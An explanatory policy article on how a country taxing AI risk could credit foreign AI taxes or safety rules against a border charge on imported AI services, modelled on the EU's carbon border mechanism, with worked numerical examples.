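# Crediting foreign AI safety regimes against border charges on AI services

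## What is a border charge on AI services, and what does crediting mean?

A border charge on AI services is a levy that a country collects when people, companies or public bodies on its territory buy the use of an AI model from abroad. It matches a tax the country places on its own AI developers for the harm their models may do to others. Crediting means lowering the charge for a foreign developer that already pays a comparable tax or works under binding safety rules at home. No government appears to levy such a charge as of early December 2026. The nearest existing scheme is the European Union's charge on the carbon emissions behind imported steel, cement and similar goods, and much of what we can say about crediting AI regimes is inferred from it.

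### The harm and the tax on it

An externality is a cost that an activity imposes on outsiders, who are not compensated for it, and that market prices leave out. *Taxing Artificial Intelligence* (Faivre and Cen, 2026), a survey of possible AI taxes, describes the externalities of AI, two of which matter most here. A model that makes cyberattacks cheaper earns money for its developer, while the victims pay for the damage and for stronger defenses. Work on the most capable models also exposes everyone to a small chance of very large damage, for instance if people lose control of a system or someone uses one to build a biological weapon. In *Racing to Safety* (2026), the legal scholars Eyal-Cohen and Arbel argue that AI companies spend tens to hundreds of times more on making systems powerful than on making them safe because the companies keep the rewards while the public bears the worst risks.

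The standard remedy goes back to the economist Arthur Pigou, who in 1920 used industrial smoke as one of his examples. The government taxes a harmful activity at a rate equal to the harm that one more unit of it does to other people. Under an AI risk tax, a developer would pay in proportion to the expected harm of its models, which is the sum of each possible harm multiplied by its probability. Suppose a model has a one-in-a-thousand chance each year of causing $10 billion of damage to others. The expected harm from this danger alone is $10 million a year. A safeguard that costs $1 million a year and halves the chance would prevent $5 million of expected harm, but an untaxed developer would bear the whole cost and see little of the benefit. With a tax of $1 per $1 of expected harm, installing the safeguard would cut the developer's tax bill by $5 million a year, giving it a commercial reason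 to do so.

Faivre and Cen point out that a developer can also respond by doing less of the taxed activity or by raising prices, which reduces demand. It can also pay the tax and change nothing. Under Pigou's logic, that outcome is acceptable where a precaution would cost more than the harm it prevents, though the argument is much weaker for harm that no payment can undo.

### Leakage and the charge on imports

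A tax on domestic developers encourages leakage, which means that risky activity moves outside the tax's reach. A developer may shift its data centers, training runs or intellectual property to a country with lower taxes and keep serving the same customers. Or it may stay and lose customers to foreign rivals whose prices don't include the tax. Wossnig (2026), in *Simulating a Post-Automation Economy*, notes this second worry in the American debate, where the commentator Dave Friedman objects that taxing domestic providers in effect subsidizes foreign ones. Leddy, in *Experts unpack proliferating AI tax proposals*, reports that analysts at the Tax Foundation, a think tank, make a similar point about two Senate proposals on data centers. Neither proposal covers data centers outside the United States, so both may drive investment overseas.

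These are predictions, since no AI risk tax exists whose leakage could be measured. But leakage would do more harm than it does with an ordinary revenue tax. It would not only lose the treasury money but also leave the danger in place, because a model that helps an attacker works just as well from a server in another country.

Faivre and Cen see a case for taxing consumption because customers move less easily than servers. Wossnig's simulation gives this some support. In his model of a country that buys its AI from foreign owners, taxes on corporate profits, computing power or tokens (the small chunks of text that models process) largely miss the income that flows abroad, while a levy on AI revenue earned inside the country reaches it wherever the servers are. Wossnig studies public revenue and the ownership of capital, so his result bears on whether a charge can reach foreign sellers but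 leaves open whether they would then make safer models.

A border charge would have to cover at least three kinds of purchase:

- access through an application programming interface (API), by which a customer's software sends requests to a model on the developer's servers;
- subscriptions to chatbots and AI agents;
- AI built into other software, such as a foreign bookkeeping program that runs on a model.

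A border charge is harder to apply to AI built into other software, because the invoice shows the price of the whole program and the model inside may come from a different company in a third country. AI services don't pass through customs, but governments outside the United States already tax digital and cloud services by making the seller collect the tax at checkout, and they could probably collect a border charge the same way.

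Open-weight models, which anyone can download and run, pose a different problem, since there may be no foreign seller to charge. One American bill, described below, makes the company that deploys such a model pay in some cases. An importing country could copy that rule.

A charge on purchases suits harm that grows with use. Faivre and Cen argue that where harm arises in production and is hard to reverse, a tax should attach close to production. A developer that trains a dangerous model abroad and sells nothing in the importing country would owe no border charge.

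### What governments and scholars have proposed

*34 Ways to Tax AI* (Ramzanali, October 2026) lists taxes that American lawmakers have enacted, have proposed or could adopt. None of the 34 is based on a model's risk, and none is a border charge on AI services. The nearest entries are a tariff on AI chips, which falls on hardware, and a digital services tax, which falls on the revenue that large online companies earn from users in a country.

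In June 2026 President Trump threatened a 100% tariff on countries that impose digital services taxes and singled out European nations, according to the Associated Press' *Trump threatens 100% tariff on countries that impose digital services tax* (2026). A border charge on AI services would fall heavily on American developers, so a similar reaction seems likely. In November Trump promised "a tremendous tax" on American technology companies that build AI data centers abroad, but he gave no details and said he had not yet told his officials, according to the Associated Press' *U.S. Tech Companies that Build AI Data Centers in Other Countries* (2026). That plan concerns where American firms put their hardware and would not tax imported AI services.

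Eyal-Cohen and Arbel have done the most among scholars to connect taxation with AI safety. They propose a tax credit for safety research, incentives for consumers who buy secure AI products, and recapturing tax benefits from unsafe developers to fund public safety work. The earlier draft of their article, *Tax Levers for a Safer AI Future* (2025), also called for corrective (Pigouvian) taxes and for surcharges that rise with the seriousness of the case. The advocacy group Americans for Responsible Innovation also proposed a subsidy. Axios' *Tech advocates push AI tax incentive in reconciliation* (2025) describes the plan as a 25% credit for AI security research, open to companies that spend more than in the previous year and publish their findings.

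The reason for preferring subsidies is that, as Eyal-Cohen and Arbel observe, the usual regulatory tools are largely unavailable because people see them as a handicap for American firms alone. A subsidy handicaps no firm and gives no developer a reason to leave, so it needs no border charge. But it doesn't make developers pay for the risk that remains after the subsidized research. A risk tax with a border charge addresses the same complaint by imposing the cost on foreign sellers as well.

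Faivre and Cen do not recommend any one tax. They consider taxes on excess profits to address the dangers of very large models, but concede that such taxes do not price any particular harm. They also discuss lower taxes for developers whose systems do well on safety benchmarks, but warn that firms may learn to pass the benchmarks while the underlying risk hardly changes. Crediting a foreign safety regime raises the same problem.

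Most of the American proposals of 2026 have other aims. Representative Greg Casar's *AI Tax and Work Protection Act* (2026), introduced in the House on August 6 and before two committees, is mainly about jobs. A company would pay on the value of the tokens it sells or on its revenue from AI products, whichever is higher, at a rate that rises with unemployment. The money would fund a new jobs agency, according to the Office of Rep. Greg Casar's *Casar Leads Introduction of New Bill To Protect Workers* (2026). For open-weight models, the company that deploys the model would pay if it uses the model to cut workforce costs. Senator Bernie Sanders wants a one-time 50% tax, payable in stock, on AI companies with more than $200 million in gross receipts from AI, according to Leddy's *Sanders calls for tax on 'systemically important AI activity,' payable in equity*. The stock would go into a sovereign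 wealth fund that pays Americans a dividend. Representative Andrea Salinas proposes a tax of one cent per kilowatt-hour on the electricity that large data centers use, and expects it to raise $1.76 billion a year.

European proposals are less developed. The politician Pasquale Tridico called for a Europe-wide tax on AI in 2024 but admitted that he was unsure how to design one, according to Bloomberg Government's *Nations Are Angling for Ways to Tax AI. Defining How Is Elusive* (2026).

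Under the Casar bill, a careful developer and a reckless one with the same sales would owe the same amount. *As the US debates taxing AI, why should Latvia care?*, by Kravcenko, points out that tokens are not a unit of social cost and that their number depends on technical choices, such as how a provider splits up text. The Tax Policy Center's *AI Tax Debate Misses The Threat That's Already Here* describes a further conflict between reducing AI use and raising revenue. A tax that sharply reduces AI use shrinks its own base, so one that raises a lot of money probably does little to slow AI down. A good AI risk tax might collect little, because developers would have found it cheaper to remove the risk. Foreign taxes considered for credit may well be designed to raise revenue, and a developer can pay a lot under such a tax without having any reason to make its model safer.

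### The carbon border charge as a model

The best available model for a border charge on AI services is the European Union's Carbon Border Adjustment Mechanism (CBAM). Inside the EU, heavy industry needs an allowance for each tonne of carbon dioxide it emits, and CBAM puts a matching cost on foreign producers who sell there. It covers aluminum, cement, electricity, fertilizers, hydrogen, and iron and steel. Companies that import more than 50 tonnes of such goods a year must declare the emissions from producing them and surrender a corresponding number of certificates. According to the European Commission's *Carbon Border Adjustment Mechanism*, the price of a certificate follows the auction price of EU allowances, and an importer can deduct any carbon price it can prove was already paid during production. The full regime has applied since January 1, 2026, but no certificates have been sold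 yet, because those for 2026 imports go on sale on February 1, 2027, according to VATupdate. ICAP, an international partnership on carbon markets, gives September 30, 2027 as the first deadline for surrendering them.

By inference, a country could also charge an AI service for something that happened abroad, at the rate a domestic producer would face. Measurement is harder for AI than for steel. The emissions from making a tonne of steel have already occurred when it reaches the port, so someone can count them. Most of the harm from an AI service comes after the customer pays for it, and depends partly on what the customer does next.

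### The basic rule and a worked example

The rule for the charge fits on one line:

**charge = (domestic rate − effective foreign rate) × assessed expected harm, never below zero**

The domestic rate is what developers in the importing country pay per dollar of expected harm. The effective foreign rate is what the foreign developer pays per dollar of expected harm in its home jurisdiction, after rebates, free allowances and other compensation. The assessed expected harm is the official estimate of expected harm from the services the developer sells in the importing country.

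The figures in this example are invented. The importing country charges $1 of tax for each $1 of expected harm. A foreign model without special precautions causes $8 of expected harm for every $100 of sales, and its developer sells $500 million of services a year in the importing country. The assessed expected harm is 8% of $500 million, or $40 million a year. If the home jurisdiction taxes none of it, the effective foreign rate is zero and the border charge is the full $40 million. A domestic competitor with the same sales and risk would also pay $40 million, so the tax gives customers no reason to prefer one over the other. If the foreign developer makes its model safer and the assessment reflects this, its charge falls by $1 for each $1 of expected harm avoided.

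If the home jurisdiction taxes the same harm at an effective 25 cents per dollar, the developer pays $10 million at home and $30 million at the border. If the home rate were $1.25, the subtraction would give minus $10 million, but the border charge cannot fall below zero, so the importing country would collect nothing and refund nothing.

An importing country can lower the charge in three ways, each requiring different evidence. First, it can deduct a tax that the developer has paid, as in the case just given, if there is proof of the payment and of what the tax was for. Second, it can give credit for a safety standard, a binding rule that requires precautions but charges nothing for the remaining risk. Those precautions may already have lowered the estimate of harm. Because a standard has no tax rate to put into the formula, the importing country must convert it into a price to give any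 further credit. Third, it can exempt a whole jurisdiction after formally deciding that the regime there achieves enough.

An exemption removes the $40 million and saves the considerable work of assessing the individual model. But it also frees even the least careful developer in the exempt jurisdiction from the charge. Other developers then have a motive to move there, and if its rules are weaker in practice than on paper, the leakage starts again.

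## Why should foreign taxes or rules reduce the charge at all?

The simplest border charge would ignore the developer's home jurisdiction. Every foreign developer would pay $1 per $1 of assessed harm, officials would not need to study foreign tax law, and the importing country would collect more money. Crediting is justified only if its benefits outweigh the lost simplicity and revenue.

### Charging the same risk twice

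The foreign developer in the worked example pays $10 million at home on $40 million of expected harm. Without a credit, it would also owe the full $40 million at the border, for a total of $50 million, which is $10 million more than its domestic rival pays. This is unfair, and it also sets the wrong price. The developer would pay $1.25 per $1 of expected harm, so it would gain by spending $1.20 on a safeguard that prevents only $1 of harm.

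Boute (2024), in *Accounting for carbon pricing in third countries*, argues that fairness requires CBAM to credit foreign carbon prices, because it would otherwise penalize exporters who already pay one. This argument depends on both governments taxing the same harm. If the home tax counted only harm to the home jurisdiction's residents, and the border charge counted only harm in the importing country, the developer would owe both because each would cover a different harm.

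The argument is weaker for a safety standard. Suppose a binding rule in a developer's home country forces it to install safeguards that cut expected harm from $40 million to $24 million. The border charge falls to $24 million without any credit, because it is based on the assessed harm. A domestic developer with the same safeguards would also have paid for them and would owe the same $24 million. A further reduction makes sense mainly where the assessment doesn't reflect the safeguards, for instance because officials used a default value (a standard figure for models without their own documentation).

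### Leakage and equal burdens

If the home jurisdiction also charges $1 per $1 of expected harm, a developer saves nothing by moving there. A second charge at the border would then have no leakage to prevent and would work as an ordinary tariff. The CBAM regulation follows this reasoning by exempting goods from countries that take part in the EU's carbon market or have fully linked their own market to it, as long as producers there actually bear the carbon price.

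However, the burden has to be equal across a company's whole business. Fischer and Mehling (2026), in *Recognizing Third-Country Carbon Prices Under the European CBAM*, point out that companies use their average costs to decide where to produce and which markets to enter. A steelmaker that pays for carbon only on its shipments to Europe keeps its cost advantage everywhere else. By inference, an AI developer that pays only on its sales to the importing country would still gain by moving abroad, since the rest of its business would go untaxed.

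### What a foreign government gains

Resources for the Future's *How Carbon Border Adjustments Might Drive Global Climate Policy Momentum*, a 2024 report from an American research institute, uses Mozambique to explain the incentive. The country sent more than 95% of its aluminum exports to the EU in 2019. Its aluminum companies will probably face the EU's carbon price whatever Mozambique does. If the government introduces an equal price, the companies are no worse off, and the money goes to Mozambique's treasury instead of Europe's. A government that already wanted a carbon price can also tell its industry that Europe would collect the money anyway.

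Most exporting countries depend less on Europe. Fischer and Mehling cite an estimate that exports to the EU commonly make up only 1% to 6% of a country's output of the goods concerned. A domestic carbon price also applies to the rest of that output, and Mehling told Renewable Matter that this makes it unpopular with emitters.

Suppose the AI developer in the example sells $5 billion of services worldwide, with $400 million of expected harm, and the importing country accounts for a tenth of both. If the home government charges $1 of tax per $1 of expected harm worldwide, the developer pays $400 million at home and gets a $40 million credit at the border. The credit covers only a tenth of the new tax, so the developer has good reason to lobby against the rest. If countries that buy three-quarters of its services levied the same border charge, credits would cover $300 million.

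The incentive therefore grows as border charges spread, and CBAM is expanding. On December 1, 2026, EU negotiators provisionally agreed to extend it from January 2028 to 417 more goods, made from materials such as steel and aluminum, according to The News International's *EU Council and Parliament reach deal to expand carbon border fee* (2026).

### Did CBAM spread carbon pricing?

Carbon pricing has spread. In July 2019, when the EU first discussed CBAM, governments worldwide had started or scheduled 57 pricing schemes, according to Resources for the Future. By May 2024, 75 were running and covered roughly 24% of global emissions. The European Commission's *Application of the Regulation on the Carbon Border Adjustment Mechanism* (2025) counts some 80 schemes in 95 jurisdictions, covering about 28%, and calls CBAM a catalyst. The World Bank's *Direct carbon pricing covers nearly one third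 of global emissions* (2026) gives the newest count, 87 schemes covering just over 29%. These figures include schemes with very low prices.

Counting carbon pricing schemes can't show how many exist because of CBAM, so Resources for the Future looked for its influence in the news. It counted mentions of carbon pricing and border measures in places that had no carbon price in July 2019, excluding the United States. Mentions rose about fourfold, climbed at each major step in CBAM's progress and stayed higher after the Commission presented its proposal. The researchers also tracked the total volume of news to rule out a general increase in publishing as the cause.

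The timing suggests that CBAM prompted discussion. But a search for border measures will also pick up stories about CBAM itself, and governments may discuss a tax without adopting one. The report also lists 44 policy advances in 37 countries since January 2019, but some were only under discussion, and it acknowledges that governments may have had many other reasons to act.

*Carbon pricing beyond borders* (Bahí, Fuchs and Reverdy, 2026) provides a better test, comparing 163 countries between 2014 and 2025 by how much of their trade CBAM would hit. After 2019, the more exposed countries announced significantly more carbon pricing policies. On average, one more percentage point of exposure raised the probability of adopting a policy by about 2 percent. The effect was concentrated in high- and upper-middle-income countries, and the paper suggests that poorer ones lack the technical means and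 institutions to do the same. Exposed countries may differ from others in ways that also favor carbon pricing, such as closer political ties to the EU, so the cause remains somewhat uncertain. Still, this is decent evidence that governments respond to a border charge that offers a credit, and that they did so before any importer had bought a certificate.

The spread of carbon pricing matters because CBAM alone covers only a small share of emissions. Fischer and Mehling cite estimates that the goods it covers account for 0.15% to 0.6% of global emissions. New or expanding schemes in China, Brazil, India, Indonesia, Turkey and Vietnam could price a further 12.5%.

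### From many exporters to a few

A result averaged over 163 countries is a poor guide to AI because the leading developers are concentrated in the United States and China. The importing country would be trying to influence those two governments in particular. An AI risk tax in either country would immediately cover a large part of the world's riskiest development, but there would be little left to credit if both refused to adopt one.

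The evidence from the EU's carbon border charge, CBAM, is mixed. Resources for the Future found that media interest in the United States peaked around CBAM's milestones but soon faded. The country also has little at stake. *A voluntary export fee (VEF) on pollution* (Patnaik, Wiley and Schrag, 2026) estimates the likely charge on American goods at $300 million to $400 million a year, or 2% to 3% of CBAM's projected revenue. The US government bargained instead of introducing a carbon price, and in a July 2025 trade agreement the EU promised it "additional flexibilities" in how CBAM would apply.

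China has responded more as the theory predicts, extending its carbon market to heavy industry, though it may also have had domestic reasons. The Potsdam Institute for Climate Impact Research's *How the EU's carbon price on imports strengthens climate policies globally* (2026) describes a simulation that singles out Canada, Japan, Taiwan and South Korea as likely to adopt carbon pricing because of CBAM. They are rich, trade a lot and are not great powers.

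A border charge on AI would put more American money at stake relative to the size of the industry, which would give the United States a stronger incentive both to tax AI at home and to retaliate. President Trump's threat of 100% tariffs over digital services taxes suggests that retaliation is more likely for now. Any forecast here is very tentative, but middle-sized AI exporters seem more likely than the United States to respond to a credit.

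### Rules that exist only on paper

A government could pass a strict AI law, collect credits for its developers and never enforce it. For taxes, a fairly good safeguard is to credit only money actually paid. The EU's rules of November 2026 take this approach (Haas, 2026, *EU sets rules for deducting third-country carbon costs under CBAM*). Importers must subtract free allowances, refunds and other compensation from the foreign carbon price, and an independent certifier checks claims based on actual payments. China's carbon market qualifies, but only for allowances that companies have paid for (Caixin, 2026, *中国碳市场获欧盟"碳关税"认可 但免费配额不计入抵扣*).

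A company can prove that it paid a foreign charge even if the payment did no good. Some countries let companies meet part of their carbon bill with offsets, which are certificates for emission cuts made elsewhere. Carbon Market Watch's *Carbon border adjustment mechanism (CBAM)* (2026), a response to the draft rules, objects that the EU looks only at what a company paid for its offsets. The campaign group fears that countries will raise the nominal price of poor offsets just to shrink the border charge. The draft limited this risk by recognizing offsets only within a binding domestic scheme and capping international ones at 10% of emissions.

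An AI risk tax that developers could settle by paying into a safety fund would be open to the same abuse. Compliance with safety standards is even harder to verify. When a developer ignores an unenforced rule, there is no missing payment for a certifier to find, so someone has to inspect what the developer did.

### Whose harm, and whose revenue?

A tonne of carbon dioxide warms the climate equally wherever a factory releases it, so the EU has no special claim to compensation for the damage from a tonne released in Turkey. Much of the harm from AI is more local. If criminals in the importing country use a foreign model to attack hospitals there, that country pays for the repairs, but under a full credit the developer's home jurisdiction keeps the tax.

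The complaint is stronger if customers in the importing country bear the charge. Resources for the Future expects them to bear most of a border charge through higher prices, because foreign steel sellers can usually sell elsewhere. If the same were true of AI, those customers would be funding a foreign treasury. It may be less true of AI, since a few companies with large pricing power could absorb part of the charge.

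One reply is that the tax encourages care because the developer has to pay it, regardless of which government receives it. A developer that pays $1 for each $1 of expected harm has the same reason to be careful whether the money goes to Washington or Brussels. This addresses safety but not fairness, since the importing country must still pay for damage, such as to its hospitals, with less tax revenue.

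How much a foreign tax or rule reduces the charge should probably depend on the kind of harm. An engineered pandemic or the loss of control over an AI system could harm everyone, as carbon emissions do, so the case for a full credit is strong. When the harm is fraud or cyberattacks inside the importing country, that country has a good claim to the revenue. The two governments could avoid taxing the developer twice by agreeing that each taxes only the harm on its own territory. If the importing country refused the credit without such an agreement, the developer would pay twice and its home government would lose its reason to tax those sales.

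### Taxes created to collect the credit

A soak-up tax is one that a government introduces only to capture money that another country would otherwise collect. Patnaik and colleagues propose something very close to this in an April 2026 article published by the Brookings Institution, a Washington think tank. They would prefer a general American carbon price but consider it politically unachievable for now.

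Under their plan, an American exporter could choose to pay the US government a carbon fee on goods bound for the EU, at the same rate as CBAM. It would file the same data on quantities and emissions that CBAM requires. The European importer would then show proof of payment and deduct the fee from its CBAM charge. Up to $400 million a year could stay in the United States. To attract companies, the government could put the money into a fund for cleaner manufacturing, open only to those that pay.

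The fee is voluntary because the US Constitution forbids taxes on "Articles exported from any State." That ban may not cover a tax on AI services sold abroad, since a service may not count as an article. Patnaik and colleagues note that the Trump administration's levy on AI chip sales to China has survived so far because the chipmakers, who could sue, prefer it to the earlier restrictions on those sales.

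They acknowledge that the fund might count as a rebate, which CBAM would subtract, and that the plan fails if the EU refuses the deduction. The November rules appear to disallow it because, as Haas reports, a creditable carbon price must be binding and cover goods sold at home as well as exports.

A fee on exports alone also does little to change what a company does at home. The developer in the earlier example causes $400 million of expected harm worldwide, $40 million of it through sales to the importing country. A safeguard that halves the harm everywhere costs $100 million a year. Under an export fee of $1 per $1 of expected harm, the safeguard would save the developer only $20 million, so the developer wouldn't install it. A home tax at the same rate on all sales would raise the saving to $200 million, which is enough to justify the safeguard. The border charge would have created the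 same $20 million incentive without the export fee, so the fee only changes which government collects the money.

An AI model, unlike a ton of steel, often serves customers in every country, so a safeguard trained into it protects all of them. If the safeguard above cost only $15 million, the developer would install it even under an export fee. But many safeguards, such as filters on the model's answers or checks on its users, are outside the model, and a developer can switch these on for one country only. Resources for the Future describes the equivalent in carbon trade, where producers may send their cleanest goods to Europe and the dirtier ones elsewhere.

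### Letting the exporting country keep the revenue

Fischer and Mehling agree that payments on exports alone should not earn a deduction, with a possible exception for the poorest countries. But they want other exporting countries to keep more of the money. They argue that the EU designed CBAM to prevent leakage and does not need the revenue. Few developing countries can match the European carbon price soon, and taking money from their exporters is hard to reconcile with the rich countries' promise to mobilize at least $300 billion a year in climate finance by 2035. Resentment could also lead to legal challenges.

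Fischer and Mehling propose that a country that already has a binding carbon price close the gap to the European price itself. It could take back free allowances and rebates on exported goods, make exporters buy extra offsets, or make them pay more tax or buy more allowances than domestic law otherwise requires. Fischer and Mehling rate these options as follows, based on judgment rather than measurement.

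| Way to close the gap | Spread of carbon pricing | Revenue kept at home | Protection against leakage | Administrative complexity |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Take back free allowances and rebates | Strong | High | Moderate to strong | Moderate |
| Buy extra offsets | Weak to moderate | Partial | Moderate | High, if offsets must meet quality criteria |
| Pay extra tax or buy extra allowances | Moderate to strong | High | Moderate to strong | Low to moderate |

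They prefer that governments make these payments compulsory, because a voluntary payment fits poorly with the EU's definition of a carbon price.

For AI, taking back rebates can also preserve the developer's incentive to make its model safer, an advantage the table doesn't show. Suppose the home jurisdiction sets its tax at $1 per $1 of expected harm but gives our developer a fixed rebate of $300 million, so it pays $100 million on its $400 million of harm. The government withdraws $30 million of the rebate for sales to the importing country. The developer pays $130 million in all and owes nothing at the border. Because the rebate doesn't shrink when the model becomes safer, the $100 million safeguard still saves the developer $200 million in tax.

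Now suppose the home jurisdiction has a plain 25-cent tax and adds 75 cents on sales to the importing country. The bill is again $130 million, but the safeguard would save only $65 million, so the developer wouldn't install it. Extra offsets have no obvious counterpart in AI. The closest might be paying for outside safety research, but nobody could say with much confidence how much harm a given payment prevents.

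The fairness argument applies less well to AI than to carbon. With carbon, the money would flow from poorer exporting countries to Europe. The largest sellers of AI are in the United States and China, and many of the countries that buy from them are poorer than the United States. If the exporting country keeps the revenue, customers in Kenya or Brazil could contribute to the American budget. An importing country might still accept this if the exporting country taxes everything its developers do, because such a tax can cover a dangerous model that is never sold abroad.

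## How would a tax already paid abroad be deducted?

The EU has the most detailed rule in operation for deducting a foreign price at the border. Article 9 of the CBAM Regulation lets an importer surrender fewer certificates only for a carbon price "effectively paid" abroad, and requires the importer to account for "any rebate or other form of compensation." The European Commission set out the calculation in Implementing Regulation (EU) 2026/2498, published on November 16, 2026, after a draft in May. Importers had already reported foreign carbon prices during a trial period from October 2023 to December 2025, and Fastmarkets' *EU draft lays down rules on how prices paid abroad affect CBAM* notes that the Commission drew on those reports. A country planning a border charge on AI could start with a similar trial.

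### Which payments the EU accepts

According to Haas, the EU accepts carbon taxes, levies and fees, along with payments under compulsory emissions trading systems like its own. It also accepts payments under baseline-and-credit systems, in which the government gives each company a target, and companies that miss it must buy credits from those that beat it. A scheme that covers only exports doesn't count.

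The payment must also relate to the emissions from making the imported product. Fastmarkets reported that the May draft had the same condition. A carbon tax on a steelmaker's delivery trucks therefore cannot be deducted. Neither can the cost of cleaner equipment that a rule forces the steelmaker to install, because the rule puts no price on a tonne of carbon.

Fuel taxes are a harder case because a liter of diesel always releases about the same amount of carbon dioxide, so economists often treat a diesel tax as an indirect carbon price. But the CBAM Regulation defines a carbon price as money paid under an emissions reduction scheme and calculated on greenhouse gases, which rules out a fuel tax calculated on liters. This strictness has practical reasons. If the EU credited every energy tax, it would also have to subtract every energy subsidy, and European producers pay energy taxes on top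 of their carbon costs.

*Türkiye'nin emisyon ticaret sistemi AB'nin karbon tüzüğünde yer aldı* (Taşkın, 2026) reports that an annex to the final regulation lists recognized schemes, including those of Turkey, China, India, South Korea and the United Kingdom. *Carbon Credits, Not Carbon Prices* (Shukla and Shandilya, 2026) had argued in July that the Indian scheme might fail Article 9. Recognition only makes a deduction possible. An Indian company that meets its target buys no credits, so it has no payment to deduct.

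### From a payment to a smaller bill

For example, a shipment of steel might come from a country with a carbon price equal to €10 a tonne, where producing it released 2,000 tonnes of carbon dioxide. These figures are invented, and they leave out the relief that importers get while European producers still receive some free allowances.

1. The plant works out what it owed on the shipment's emissions, including those from precursors (intermediate materials such as pig iron). At €10 a tonne, that is €20,000.
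2. It subtracts free allowances, exemptions, reduced rates, refunds and other compensation. Suppose for now that there were none.
3. The importer converts the payment into euros at the Commission's annual exchange rate.
4. The importer divides the result by the year's average certificate price. At €75, the €20,000 is worth about 267 certificates.
5. The importer surrenders the remaining 1,733 certificates instead of 2,000.

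For 2026, the European Commission sets the certificate price quarterly, and the first-quarter price was €75.36. A foreign price of €10 therefore removes only about 13% of the bill. Global ELR's *European Commission publishes draft implementing rules on CBAM carbon price deductions* (2026) likewise notes that, under the draft, a low foreign price earns a modest deduction and the importer pays the rest.

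### What "effectively paid" means for China

China gives companies most of their allowances free, so the EU's refusal to count free allowances matters a great deal there.

Suppose the steel plant is in China, receives free allowances for 95% of its emissions and buys the rest at €10 a tonne. It has paid €1,000 on the shipment, or 50 cents per tonne of emissions, so the deduction falls from 267 certificates to 13. If free allowances covered all its emissions, the deduction would be zero, even if allowances in China traded at €10.

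Free allowances leave the incentive to cut emissions intact, because a plant that emits one tonne less can sell the spare allowance for €10 or buy one fewer. But the plant's average cost is only 50 cents a tonne, and average cost matters more for leakage, so the EU's choice fits the purpose of the charge. That choice also means that Beijing can win larger deductions for its exporters only by making them pay for more of their allowances.

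Resources for the Future's *Accounting for the Carbon Price Paid in a Country of Origin* warns that a company could inflate its deduction by assigning its free allowances to goods it sells at home and its purchased ones to exports. If our plant sends 5% of its output to Europe, it could claim to have paid €10 on every exported tonne. The deduction would go back up to 267 certificates, although the plant had paid nothing extra. Averaging the cost over everything the plant makes would prevent this, but Resources for the Future cautions that the calculation gets complicated when a plant makes many products or a supply chain runs through several plants.

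### Default prices and proof of payment

An importing country can credit what each company actually paid, in which case the company must produce the documents. Or it can credit the average price in the foreign country, net of average rebates, and do the research itself. The EU combines the two. Importers with actual emissions data may deduct either a certified payment or a default price published by the Commission, while those that rely on default emissions must use the default price.

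If companies can choose between a default price and the price they can prove they paid, a default set at the average gives them too much credit. Suppose one foreign plant pays €10 a tonne, another of the same size pays €2, and the Commission sets the default at €6. The first plant will document its €10, and the second will take the €6. Together they get credit for €16 when they paid €12. The default should therefore be near the bottom of the range, so that companies that paid more have a reason to prove it and the others gain little.

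Claims based on actual payments require a report on the Commission's electronic template. The plant must supply payment records, allowance transactions, emissions verification documents and details of any compensation. An accredited, independent certifier then checks them to "reasonable assurance", the auditing term for high but not absolute confidence.

### The same steps for an AI service

The AI developer in the earlier example sells $500 million of services a year in the importing country. Suppose it has added safeguards, so officials now measure its expected harm at $6.50 per $100 of sales instead of $8. The border charge before any credit is $32.5 million. The home jurisdiction taxes the same harm at 40 cents per $1 and, in the second case, refunds half of the tax.

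| | No rebate | Half of the tax rebated |
|---|---|---|
| Charge before credit | $32.5 million | $32.5 million |
| Credit for tax paid at home | $13 million | $6.5 million |
| Due at the border | $19.5 million | $26 million |
| Total the developer pays | $32.5 million | $32.5 million |

The developer pays the same total in both cases. A home government that quietly refunds the tax gains no advantage for its developers in this market and gives up $6.5 million to the importing country. This is the main reason to credit only net payments.

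The rule works only if the developer can't choose which sales the rebate applies to. The developer sells $5 billion of services worldwide, with $325 million of expected harm, so it owes $130 million in tax at home and gets $65 million back. It might claim that the whole rebate was for customers elsewhere and ask for the full $13 million credit. The importing country should instead divide the rebate in proportion to the harm taxed, which assigns a tenth of it, $6.5 million, to sales in that country.

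AI harm also has no common unit like the tonne of carbon dioxide, which is the same everywhere, so two governments may put very different values on the same danger. Suppose the home jurisdiction estimates the expected harm from these sales at $16.25 million and taxes it at 80 cents per $1. The developer still pays $13 million. If the importing country subtracted the foreign rate from its own, it would credit 80 cents per $1 of its own $32.5 million harm estimate, or $26 million, which is twice what the developer paid. The importing country should instead deduct the amount paid, or recalculate the foreign rate using its own estimate of harm.

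Proving a tax payment for AI should be easier than proving the cost of thousands of traded allowances. Establishing who may claim the credit is harder. A developer may sell its model directly, through a cloud provider and inside other companies' software, and each seller might ask for credit for the same tax. The importing country would probably need a register in which the developer names the one seller that may claim each dollar of tax.

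### A one-off tax on training

Some harm comes from training a powerful model, for instance if the model escapes its developer's control before release. A home jurisdiction might therefore tax the training in a single payment. To credit this tax, an importing country has to spread it over the services the model later provides.

Suppose the tax is $200 million and the developer expects $10 billion in worldwide sales over the model's life. The tax is then 2 cents per $1 of sales, so the developer would get a $10 million credit on $500 million of sales in the importing country. If it paid no other tax at home, it would owe $22.5 million at the border.

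The credit rate depends on a sales forecast, and the developer profits if the forecast is too low. If forecast sales are $4 billion, the credit rises to 5 cents per $1. If the model then earns $10 billion and every importing country grants a credit at that rate, the developer would receive $500 million in credits for a $200 million tax. An importing country could make the credit provisional and correct it as sales come in.

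It could also avoid forecasting revenue by spreading the tax evenly over a fixed period. Over two years, the developer would have $100 million a year to claim. If it made a tenth of that year's sales in the importing country, the credit would again be $10 million. Officials would still have to guess how long a model stays in use, but one standard period for all developers leaves less room for manipulation.

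The deduction is also harder to calculate for successor models. A developer may use the taxed model to train a smaller, cheaper one, which may then account for most of its sales. CBAM offers a precedent because it counts the carbon price paid on precursors, such as pig iron, toward the finished steel. Steelmakers can track pig iron by weight, but no equally natural measure exists for how much of one AI model goes into another, so the importing country would probably have to split the tax between the models according to their revenue.

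The company that deploys an open-weight model owes the border charge, but the developer paid the training tax and may have hardly any sales of its own to credit it against. Rules could let the developer pass its credit on to deployers, but only if it knew who was using the model and how much business they did with it. I expect most of the credit would go unclaimed.

If the border charge covers only harm that customers do with the model, no credit is due for a foreign tax on accidents during training, because that tax covers a different harm.

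### Subsidies that undo the tax

A government can return a tax indirectly. Suppose the home jurisdiction collects its $130 million but lets the developer use a state data center for $60 million less than the market price. If the discount counts as compensation, the importing country assigns a tenth of it, $6 million, to the sales in question, and the credit falls from $13 million to $7 million.

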